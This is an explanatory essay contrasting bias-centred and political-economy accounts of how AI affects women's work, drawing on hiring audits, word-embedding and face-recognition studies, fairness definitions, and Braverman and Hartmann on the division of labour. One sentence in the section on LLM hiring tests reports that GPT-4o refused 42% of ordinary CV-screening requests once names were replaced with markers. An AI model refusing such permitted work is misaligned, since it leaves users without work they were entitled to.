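# Bias and the Division of Labour: Two Accounts of How AI Affects Women's Work

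## What the two sides disagree about

Artificial intelligence affects women's working lives in two main ways. Employers use it to make decisions about individual people, such as whom to interview, and to do tasks that workers, many of them women, used to do. Critics of AI disagree about which of these matters more. Some make a bias-centred critique, looking for unequal treatment or portrayal of women in AI's data, models and outputs, or in the teams that build it. Others use political-economy analysis, explaining AI's effects through ownership, profit, bargaining power, state policy and the way a society shares out paid and unpaid work.

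Suppose an insurance company buys one AI system both to rank job applications and to take minutes, book travel, keep diaries and draft routine letters. The clerical tasks used to fill most of the day for the company's forty secretaries, thirty-nine of them women.

A bias-centred critic first examines the ranking. She compares how many women and how many men the system puts forward, looks at the past hiring decisions the vendor trained it on, and checks whether a CV gap for childcare counts against an applicant. A political-economy critic first asks how many secretaries the company will keep, what it will pay them, and what work they will do. She also asks whether the secretaries had any say in this and who gets the money the company saves.

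The two inquiries can lead to opposite conclusions about the same purchase. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for the vacancies and the system puts forward 20 of each, so it passes a check of its ranking. Over the same two years, 25 secretaries retire or leave, and the company advertises none of their posts. It dismisses nobody, and the check doesn't detect the lost posts because nobody could apply for them. Conversely, the company could keep every secretary but use a system that marks down the women among them whenever they apply for better jobs.

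The secretarial half of this example closely resembles a real case. *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University who uses Copilot and ChatGPT to take meeting notes. She says work that once took her hours now takes under five minutes. She still has her job, and she now takes part in the meetings. Her occupation, however, has shrunk. About 3.5 million Americans worked as secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004, nearly 97% of them women. Twenty years later there were 2.1 million, although the workforce as a whole had grown. Word processing, transcription and scheduling software all contributed to the decline, which began decades before chatbots arrived.

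### What "bias" means

The word "bias" has at least four meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. The philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define it most generally as a systematic deviation of an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some norm or standard. Whether an algorithm counts as biased therefore depends on which standard is used.

If the standard is statistical, bias is a kind of error. A model that predicts every new employee will stay six months longer than they actually do is biased in this sense, though it may not wrong anyone.

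Skewed data are a different problem, with several causes. If the company has promoted men over women for thirty years, accurate records will reflect that, and a model trained on them will tend to reproduce the pattern. The records may also be faulty, because they leave some people out or contain managers' prejudiced ratings. And the company has no record of how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Fazelpour and Danks examine these problems for a university that predicts which students will succeed, and the same problems arise in hiring.

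Bias can also mean unfair treatment. In a 1996 paper, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied the term to computer systems that deny someone an opportunity or a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. This can happen even when the data are accurate, so correcting the data won't always fix it. Stinson's *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) gives an example from Toronto, where school boards in 2020 assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order of surname. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet went without. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks to start.

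The fourth meaning is stereotyped portrayal, such as when a system that drafts letters assumes that every director is a man and every secretary is a woman. This counts as bias even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it.

Confusion among these meanings has caused some bitter arguments. In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased" and that training the same tool on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, disputed this, and hundreds of people joined in. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) writes that the participants had very different understandings of "bias". Researchers can also be unclear about bias.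 In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they studied was harmful, or to whom.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

*The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, distinguished harms of allocation from harms of representation. Crawford also presented a breakdown of such harms that year in a keynote at one of the main machine-learning conferences, Gizmodo reported. As Blodgett and colleagues define them, a harm of allocation arises when an automated system allocates resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs, unfairly to different social groups. A harm of representation arises when a system shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or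 fails to recognise that they exist.

At the insurance company, a ranking that marks women down is a harm of allocation. An image search that returns more men than women for the word "doctor", an example in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), is a harm of representation. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes harms of allocation as transactional, because each involves a decision, made at a particular time, that someone can examine. Harms of representation work slowly by shaping what people believe, and they often cause harms of allocation. A manager who has only seen women pictured as secretaries may not think of one as a director.

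Research has studied stereotypes more than harms of allocation. Of the 146 papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey, 30 cited harms of allocation as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many of the rest measured stereotypes, and some of those mentioned hiring as a later consequence without measuring it. The survey stops in May 2020 and covers only written language, so it can't be used to judge research on hiring tools.

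The twenty-five lost secretarial posts are harder to classify. Blodgett and colleagues' definition does not clearly cover them, because minute-taking software allocates nothing and the company's managers decide how many secretaries to employ. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) likewise ties harms of allocation to algorithmic decisions that affect groups unevenly. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) uses a looser wording, which requires only that AI systems result in an inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities and burdens. The loss of twenty-five posts in an occupation made up almost entirely of women could well meet that description.

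So a bias-centred critic can include the secretaries by choosing a broader definition, but the usual measurements would still leave them out. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that formal definitions of fairness tend to cover a single decision-making system. Employers use automated personality tests mostly to screen low-paid workers, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire psychologists or software engineers. Comparing applicants within one such test would not reveal that pattern.

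### The vocabulary of work

Political economy is the study of how ownership, profit, bargaining power and state policy shape what an economy produces, who does the work and who gets the proceeds. Its central term here is the division of labour, which means who does which work, paid and unpaid, and on what terms. At the insurance company, this includes both the split between managers and secretaries and who leaves at three o'clock to collect the children.

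Occupational segregation is the concentration of women and men in different occupations. The United Nations' labour agency, the ILO, examined it in a 2026 brief on generative AI. According to the human-resources news site People Matters, the brief shows that women dominate about 19% of occupations and men about 20%, while the rest are mixed. Because of segregation, a decision about an occupation can amount to a decision about women. If a company cuts a hundred jobs evenly across a workforce that is half female, about fifty of them will be women's jobs. If it cuts a hundred secretaries' jobs instead, about ninety-seven will be women's jobs, based on the American ratio in 2004, even if no manager considers anyone's sex.

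Unpaid care work is housework and the care of children, sick people and older people, done without wages and mostly by women. In *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that it lowers the value that employers and others place on "women's work" and leaves women less time to retrain, including learning to use AI. For example, a secretary with children may need to retrain because her occupation is shrinking, but she can take her company's evening course in data analysis only if someone else can look after them.

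Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. The ILO counts 29% of female-dominated occupations as exposed to generative AI, against 16% of male-dominated ones. In the categories with the highest risk of automation, the figures are 16% and 3%, so the ratio rises from nearly two to one to more than five to one. These figures are not forecasts of unemployment, though newspapers often treat them that way. Danger, for example, kept the job after a machine took over the note-taking. The ILO expects generative AI to change the quality of jobs more widely than their number, for example through heavier workloads or closer monitoring.

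The result also depends on which kind of AI the researcher measures. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found that exposure to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is higher in female-dominated occupations, while exposure to AI innovation more broadly is higher in male-dominated ones. The claim that women are more exposed to AI is therefore true of large language models but doubtful for AI in general.

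### Who makes each argument

Computer scientists and lawyers do much of the bias-centred work, along with philosophers, journalists and civil rights groups. Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing about biased computer systems in the 1990s, but Narayanan reckons that algorithmic fairness as a movement was only a little over a decade old in 2025. Its best-known case came in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not later reoffend, the tool had flagged Black people as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Within a few years, the idea that algorithms can be biased had gone from a fringe view to a near consensus. Narayanan thinks the subject suited computer scientists because it gave them a problem they could state mathematically, and legal scholars because it gave them new puzzles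 under well-established discrimination law.

Political-economy analysis comes from sociologists of work, feminist economists and historians of technology, and it has no comparable founding moment. Its questions are older than modern AI. Zajko writes that sociologists of inequality have long studied the issues raised in debates about AI bias, using more specific terms, and he warns that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. Researchers began applying political-economy analysis to AI and women's work more recently, and *Thinking beyond Bias* (Mohla, Bagh and Guha, 2024) makes the most direct case against limiting the discussion to bias.

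The two groups overlap. Barocas, who helped to draw the distinction between allocation and representation, also wrote *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) with computer scientists and other scholars. The paper acknowledges the charge that much technical work on fairness treats the faults of the status quo as fixed. The ILO brief lists biased AI systems, women's concentration in clerical jobs and their absence from technical ones as three reasons for women's greater exposure.

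### The points in dispute

The most basic disagreement is over whether the two harms can be separated. At the insurance company they looked separate, since the ranking could be fair while the secretaries' posts disappeared. But past hiring may partly explain why thirty-nine of the forty secretaries are women. A passage of the ILO brief in HCAMag's *GenAI to hit women's jobs more than men's, ILO warns* lists biases in recruitment and promotion among the things that shape labour markets. The bias-centred critic has been studying a cause of the secretaries' trouble if unfair selection steered women into the exposed jobs, but not if fair selection would have left the occupation just as female.

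Offices bought machines long before AI, and political-economy analysts hold that employers have repeatedly used new technology to change which work women do and what it pays. This history supports their case only if the machines had an effect separate from changes in schooling, law and family life over the same years.

Counting jobs can partly answer the question of what is happening to women's employment now. Exposure scores cannot settle it, and neither can the long fall in the number of secretaries, because any effect of AI has to be separated from a decline that was already under way. Employment totals also do not show whether fair hiring would protect women in an occupation that is hiring fewer people.

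The insurance company's system also depends on workers whom the company never meets. They label, check and moderate the data that AI systems need, and are often paid by the task through an online platform, without an employment contract. Some argue that this work suits women who have to fit a job around children, while others argue that its insecurity drives women out of paid work. Which view is more accurate depends on who does the work, in which countries, and what alternatives they had.

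The last dispute is more about politics than about evidence on jobs. Companies can pay for an audit of a hiring tool without raising anyone's wages, and some critics suspect that attention to bias replaces action on jobs, pay and care. Narayanan believes that the fairness movement has prevented very little harm, but he is unsure whether it has also made matters worse. He writes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform.

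## The case for starting with bias

A woman who applies to the insurance company for a better job has to get past the system that ranks applicants before the company can offer her a salary. Critics who start with bias start there because better pay and shorter hours don't help a woman whom the system has already turned away. Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls such systems gatekeepers because they now help decide whom companies interview and who gets credit.

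Starting with bias is also practical, because a researcher can test for it by sending a system pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and counting how often the answers differ. The result applies to a particular product that a company sells or uses, so there is somebody to complain to, and perhaps to sue. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. It is much harder to identify anyone to sue when a woman cannot find work because companies are advertising fewer secretarial posts.

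### How a model learns a gender pattern

Suppose the insurance company has kept the CVs of 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants with similar experience, along with the managers' decisions. The managers hired 200 of the men and 100 of the women. The company now wants a model that ranks new applicants by how closely they resemble the people it hired.

The developers first turn each CV into numbers, for example a 1 if a certain word appears and a 0 if it doesn't. The model has a weight for every word, and an applicant's score is the sum of the weights of the words on her CV. The weights start out arbitrary. The training program compares the scores with the managers' decisions, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

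The word "women's", as in "captain of the women's hockey team", appears almost only on women's CVs. The managers rejected 90% of the women but only 80% of the men, so a negative weight on "women's" brings the scores closer to the record. Nobody has written a rule about women, and the arithmetic is the same as for a word that really does correlate with bad work.

Deleting the word "women's" doesn't solve the problem, because other details on a CV, called proxies, carry much of the same information. A women's college or a year's gap after a birth can be a proxy, and once the word is gone, training will tend to put the negative weight on details like these instead. If the company then hires from the top of the ranking, it hires mostly men, and those decisions become the training data for the next model.

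*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) includes skewed data, proxies and feedback loops in its account of algorithmic gender bias. Not every system that could pick up a strong bias does so. The study found no overt discrimination in how academic databases and Google's search engine treated professors at German universities, although male professors had more search results.

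Amazon ran into the problem with a recruiting tool it later abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the project, who said Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The training data covered ten years of applications, most of them from men.

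By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's". They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but had no guarantee that the models would not sort people by other terms. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

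Dastin's sources gave another reason for the closure besides sexism, though people often leave it out. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. It is also unclear whether any woman lost a job because of the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

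### Measuring bias in words and faces

A model can also learn about gender from ordinary text, with no hiring decisions in it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Their main example was a version of word2vec that came from Google News articles and used 300 numbers per word. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers, and subtracting one word from another often captures the relationship between them. "Man" minus "woman", for example, is close to "king" minus "queen". It is also the case that:

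man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

To measure the pattern, the researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and calculated the difference within each pair. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find *g*, the one direction that these differences mostly share. The cosine of the angle between *g* and the word "nurse" measures how far "nurse" leans towards one gender, with zero meaning no lean. Across 327 occupations, the average size of the lean was 0.08. On the simpler line from "she" to "he", the most female occupations were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most male were maestro, skipper and protégé.

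The researchers also tested whether people would recognise these patterns as stereotypes. They generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten American crowd workers. For 29 of them, or 19%, at least half the workers saw a gender stereotype, as in "nurse" and "surgeon". The researchers then removed the part of each gender-neutral word that lay along *g*, so that "nurse" ended up equally close to "he" and "she", but kept the gender of words such as "mother". The share of stereotyped analogies fell to 6%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

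This was encouraging because it suggested that developers could reduce bias without making a system worse. But Gonen and Goldberg, whom Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), later found that such methods leave some of the associations in place.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also considered the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should try to debias society instead. They replied that computers should at least not make the bias worse. In one hypothetical example, a search engine ranks the web pages of two computer science students, which are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the engine uses an embedding in which male names lie closer to computing terms, it could put John's page first and make Mary harder to find. A stereotype in a model could therefore affect someone's career.

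In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested systems already on sale from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. They ran the tests in April and May 2017. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the definitive labels for skin type.

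The three systems had overall accuracy between 87.9% and 93.7%, but their error rates varied widely by gender and skin type. For lighter-skinned men the error rates were 0.0% for Microsoft, 0.3% for IBM and 0.8% for Face++. For darker-skinned women they were 20.8%, 34.7% and 34.5%. The European portraits tended to be of better quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African ones. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits involved darker-skinned women.

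The bias-centred critic values this work for its method, although it didn't measure anyone's chances of getting a job. It gave each of three named companies a figure to try to bring down, and anybody could check later whether they had. Buolamwini and Gebru define accountability in much the same way, as reporting a system's performance for each group and working to close the gaps.

### Two definitions of a fair selection

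An error rate is enough for a system with a right answer to each photograph. For hiring, one has to decide what a fair result would be. Demographic parity requires the system to select the same proportion of each group:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

Here P(selected | woman) is the probability that the system selects an applicant, given that she is a woman. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who would do the job well:

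P(selected | woman and suitable) = P(selected | man and suitable)

Suppose ten women and ten men apply to the insurance company, which has six interview places. Eight of the women and four of the men are suitable. The company tries two rankings, and the top six applicants in each are all suitable.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Suitable applicants | 8 | 4 |
| **Ranking A selects** | 3 | 3 |
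| Share of all applicants | 3/10 = 30% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Share of suitable applicants | 3/8 = 37.5% | 3/4 = 75% |
| **Ranking B selects** | 4 | 2 |
| Share of all applicants | 4/10 = 40% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Share of suitable applicants | 4/8 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |

Ranking A meets demographic parity, but a suitable man has twice the chance of an interview that a suitable woman has. Ranking B gives suitable women and men the same chance but fails demographic parity. It would also fail the four-fifths rule, a common audit threshold under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. With six places to fill, the company could meet both definitions only by interviewing some unsuitable people instead of suitable ones.

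Conflicts like this are common. In *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) discuss the figures for COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica examined. Among defendants rated high-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A high rating therefore meant roughly the same for both groups, even though ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2017 that a system can meet both kinds of fairness condition only in rare cases.

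So "unbiased" can't mean "fair by every measure". A defender of the bias-centred approach can accept this and still prefer a written definition, because the company then has to state which kind of unfairness it will tolerate. The choice of measure also depends on how far one trusts the records. Equal opportunity needs a list of who is suitable, and if that list comes from managers who underrated women, the measure will reproduce their mistakes. Demographic parity needs no such list, but it ignores any real difference in suitability between the two groups of applicants.

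Small samples also make selection rates unreliable. With ten women in the table, one extra interview raises their selection rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara therefore argues that auditors should use statistical tests rather than compare one number with a fixed threshold. Researchers who study language models can avoid the problem by running the same test thousands of times.

### Recent tests of language models in hiring

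Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer language models they tested favoured women when screening job candidates, although many people expect such models to prefer men. They wrote fictitious profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States, gave otherwise identical candidates male or female names, and asked thirteen models whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

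A Japanese experiment also found a preference for women's names, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and submitted them to five models under twelve pairs of male and female names. On a ten-point scale, the same CV scored on average 0.162 points higher with a woman's name. The difference is small, but it could decide the order of two close candidates. The preference was strongest for secretaries and weakest for nurses, and in one of the five models it was not statistically significant.

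Both papers give the same possible explanation: developers trained the newer models to avoid discrimination against women and overcorrected. Neither experiment tested this. Whatever the cause, a man who misses an interview because of his name has also been wronged, and Gao and colleagues say that bias in either direction is undesirable.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi got very different results with a different design. They took 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and, for each one, made six mid-sized open models choose between an equally qualified "Mr X" and "Ms X". The models chose the woman for anywhere from 1.4% of jobs (Ministral) to 87.3% (Gemma). Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. An employer could therefore reverse the bias by switching models, which is a good reason to test the system it plans to use.

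Reducing the bias can be harder than finding it. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, which made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated almost the whole effect, but the software that did this replaced each name with a marker, and GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. Removing names also works only if the rest of the CV contains no strong proxies for gender, and Amazon's problem was that such proxies remained.

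### Recent tests on pay

Models that select women for interviews more often may still offer them lower pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) used 120 real CVs to ask seven models from 2023 and 2024 separate questions about hiring, qualifications and pay. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. They also generally rated women as more qualified, but most offered them less pay. The gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries, far smaller than in the American economy, where a woman working full-time earned 84 cents for every dollar paid to a man.

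Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap of similar size. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

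Only part of that gap is a response to the candidate's sex. The versions also used different adjectives, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore tested 300 CVs that were identical except for the name, title and pronouns. The male version still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where they detected this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives for the rest.

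The bias may also reach a woman through advice she asks for herself. In 2025, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* tested this by having users introduce themselves in different ways and ask what starting salary to request for a job in Denver. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, salary advice showed the most bias of the paper's three tasks, and answers to benchmark questions showed almost none.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports a larger experiment that covered more than salary. The researchers sent 86,000 requests for advice on job negotiations, varying the candidate's gender while keeping qualifications and occupation the same. In the main part, with 80,000 requests to four models, only the name and pronouns indicated gender. Every model recommended a higher salary target to men than to women. The difference ranged from $1,594 for Llama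 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, too wide a range for an average to mean much.

The models also ranked 25 things that a candidate might negotiate. They put remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and share options, relocation assistance and salary increases higher for men. The requests did not mention children or a partner. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults which items they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver, and the answers closely matched the models' ranking.

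The experiments show a less consistent bias in selection than in pay, where most models still favour men. They measure how models respond to invented requests, but not what employers do with the answers or whether job seekers follow the advice. Born and colleagues say that showing an effect on careers would require studies of people's behaviour over time.

### How far the case reaches

Much of the research on AI bias is already about economics, which is the best reply to critics who call it narrow for treating women's problems as faults in software. It covers who gets an interview, what salary she asks for and whether she can get a loan, and small differences at those points can have lasting effects. If a woman follows advice to ask for $1,594 less than a man, each gets what they ask for, and both then receive raises of 3% a year, she will have earned about $18,300 less than him after ten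 years.

Research on bias also addresses the division of labour. Born and colleagues describe their results as evidence that AI advice may reproduce it by steering women towards flexibility and care and men towards money and promotion. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured occupational segregation directly. They adjusted each model to choose the woman for exactly half of all the jobs (demographic parity), but between 21% and 38% of the women would still have had to change occupation for their distribution to match the men's. In most models the women's jobs also paid less, by between about 9% and more than half, although in one model they paid more.

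This partly answers Narayanan's complaint about measures that cover one system at a time. A system can pass a test of its overall results and still send women to lower-paid jobs, which researchers can detect by comparing occupations and wages. Critics who focus on bias can therefore reasonably claim to be studying one way women end up in different work from men.

But even this wider comparison takes the advertised jobs and their wages as fixed, and the researchers ask only who gets which job. Moving more women into the better-paid jobs would not raise the pay of the others. Demographic parity also compares only the interview rates of women and men, not the number of interviews. The company in the table above could cut its interviews from six to two and still meet demographic parity by inviting one woman and one man, 10% of each group.

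*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) found the same restriction in 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering. All of the reviews defined fairness by how a system's results were distributed. The measures they described compared groups but did not necessarily address why the groups differed.

Born and colleagues' experiment illustrates what fixing an AI adviser's bias would leave unchanged. An unbiased adviser would tell a new mother and a new father to ask for the same salary and give parental leave the same priority. Their employers could still refuse the leave, and one of the parents would still have to look after the baby.

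## The case for starting with the division of labour

In most families, the mother does most of the baby care, and critics who start with the division of labour begin with this fact. They argue that a woman's unpaid work at home and the kind of job she holds determine much of how AI will affect her, however fairly the software treats her.

Mohla, Bagh and Guha applied this view to AI in *A Material Lens to Investigate the Gendered Impact of the AI Industry*. They came from the engineering, social science and policy departments of the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay. Mohla and colleagues published a revised version, *Thinking beyond Bias*, in 2024. Both are short position papers and present no new data.

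### The argument step by step

Mohla and colleagues do not number their premises, but their reasoning amounts to this:

1. The owners of capital develop AI to make a profit, and state policy encourages them.
2. To raise profits, companies cut the cost of labour. They buy data work by the task through online platforms, use machine learning to hire and monitor staff, and automate jobs.
3. Women start from a weaker position. They have less representation in unions, do more unpaid care work, and hold many of the clerical, service and sales jobs that are easiest to automate.
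4. The same changes therefore cost women more than men. Platform workers get no maternity leave, for example, and a woman with children has less time to retrain.
5. These costs can arise even when no model treats women and men differently.

AI could make women worse off even if every system were unbiased, so researchers need to study how AI changes work as well as check it for bias.

In this argument, bias is one result of cost-cutting. Companies screen applicants by machine to save money and put up with the machine's faults. Mohla and colleagues give the example of emotion detection, which employers use in interviews and to monitor staff. It relies on the unfounded assumption that a face reliably shows what a person feels. A detector that made the same number of mistakes about women and men could pass a test for bias and still be useless. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay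 in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, makes the related point that correcting racial bias in facial recognition can expose the people it used to miss to more surveillance.

Mohla and colleagues are less careful with Amazon's recruiting tool. They write that it rejected female applicants, but Reuters reported only that it marked down some women's CVs.

### What changed between the versions

The two versions follow the same outline and cite mostly the same works, but the later one claims less.

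| Subject | Earlier version | 2024 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's main effect on women | Changes to work, more than bias | Researchers should look beyond bias |
| Platform work | It is "pushing women out of the labour force" | It raises the risk that women will leave the workforce |
| Studying AI systems in isolation | "Futile" | "Insufficient" |
| What the paper offers | A direction for research | A "framework" for research |

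In the earlier version, Mohla and colleagues rank the two harms by size, which would require measurements of both, but they measured neither. In the 2024 version, they mostly ask researchers to widen their attention, and their premises, if true, can justify that. The revision adds three illustrations but no method, so calling the result a framework overstates it. Neither version cites anything published after 2020 or discusses generative AI, the technology that the insurance company's secretaries face.

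### Why employers split jobs up

The idea that employers use machines to cheapen labour comes from labour-process theory, the study of how employers turn the hours they pay for into profitable work. An employer who hires a secretary for eight hours has bought her time, but how much work she will do in that time is not yet settled. Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that this uncertainty gives employers a reason to use supervision, rules and machinery to control how people work.

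Karl Marx began this line of analysis, and Braverman revived it in 1974 with his account of deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Braverman relied on a principle that the English mathematician Charles Babbage had set out in 1832. If one person does a whole job, the employer has to pay all day for the skill that only the hardest part requires. Splitting the job up lets the employer buy labour for the easy parts more cheaply.

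Suppose ten secretaries at the insurance company earn $30 an hour and spend 60% of their time on routine typing and filing. Other people would do the routine work for $18 an hour.

| Arrangement | Staff and hourly wages | Total per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secretaries do everything | 10 × $30 | $300 |
| Company splits the job | (4 × $30) + (6 × $18) | $228 |
| Software then does half the routine work | (4 × $30) + (3 × $18) | $174 |

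The split alone saves 24%, even though nobody works faster and the company has bought no machine. Adding the software raises the total saving to 42%, not counting the cost of the software.

These wages are invented, but employers have applied the principle on a large scale. Braverman quotes a description of an American meatpacking line with more than thirty specialised jobs and twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The men paid 50 cents did only the most delicate or difficult cutting. Splitting the work also gave managers more control, because workers who knew only one step could no longer run the whole process and were easier to replace.

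Marx tied his analysis to the theory that profit comes from paying workers less than the value they produce. Most economists now reject the theory of value behind this, but the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on it.

### From the decision to automate to the pay packet

Braverman traced the same logic in office work. In 1970 about 2.75 million Americans worked as secretaries, almost all of them women, and many companies had decided that a personal secretary for every manager cost too much. The insurance company could reorganise in the same way today.

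Senior managers make the first decision, based on the wage bill. A secretary with one boss may not have enough to do, and her boss may care more about his own convenience than about how efficiently she works. The decision can also go against middle managers, who lose a privilege.

Analysts then divide the secretary's job in two. In the system Braverman described, typing went to a "word processing center", where typists worked from managers' recorded dictation. Some offices in Germany had gone further. Managers picked numbered paragraphs from a book of standard clauses, an automatic typewriter typed them out, and the typist added the names, dates and prices. Filing, post and telephone calls went to a separate support centre, where one secretary served four to eight managers. The insurance company could give most of the typing to its AI system and do without the typists.

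Those ratios determine how many people the company keeps. A company with forty secretaries, each working for one manager, would need only five to ten of them in a support centre. Braverman wrote that companies aimed to cut secretarial staff to a half, a quarter or even less. He took much of this from a magazine for office managers, so it shows what the system's promoters hoped for, which may not be what they achieved. He had actual results for bookkeeping. One bank cut its bookkeepers from 600 to 150 within eighteen months of installing electronic machines, while its data-processing staff grew to 122, far too few to make up for the 450 lost jobs.

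Pay changes once the new jobs exist. One bank found that its encoding machines took very little training to operate, so it moved the operators' job down three grades, and average base pay fell 22%, from $68 to $53 a week. These jobs also did not lead to better ones. In 1956 the American Management Association advised employers that they did not want people to use data-processing jobs as stepping stones.

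An audit for unequal treatment could find nothing wrong with any of this, even though most of the people affected are women. Braverman wrote that a "sex barrier" assigned most office jobs to women and allowed employers to pay clerks less than any category of manual workers. But a theory about cheapening labour doesn't explain why the barrier existed.

### Why women got the worse jobs

In *The Unhappy Marriage of Marxism and Feminism*, the feminist economist Hartmann (1979) made this gap her main objection to Marxist theories of work. She argued that the pursuit of profit creates "empty places", such as typist or machine operator, but does not determine who fills them.

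Hartmann's own explanation is patriarchy, by which she means relations among men that allow them to control women's labour. Male workers gain from it because they keep the better-paid jobs and go home to wives who cook, clean and look after the children. Their interests can therefore conflict with those of employers, who may want the same women in the factory because their labour is cheap.

In Hartmann's account, the two sides settled this conflict around the start of the twentieth century with the family wage, a man's wage high enough to support a wife and children. Unions kept women out and argued for laws limiting their hours. In 1879 the president of an American cigar makers' union said, "We cannot drive the females out of the trade," but he thought factory laws could restrict how much they worked. The arrangement then reinforced itself, because low pay made women depend on husbands,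 dependence left them with the housework, and the housework kept them in low-paid jobs.

The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn found a similar conflict in British printing, where compositors, the craftsmen who set type, had long kept women out. Whiki's *Cockburn 1983*, a collection of extracts from her book *Brothers*, includes testimony that the leader of the London compositors gave to an official committee in 1907. When a member asked whether anything about the work was unsuitable for women, he said no, and agreed that the objection was simply that men already did it.

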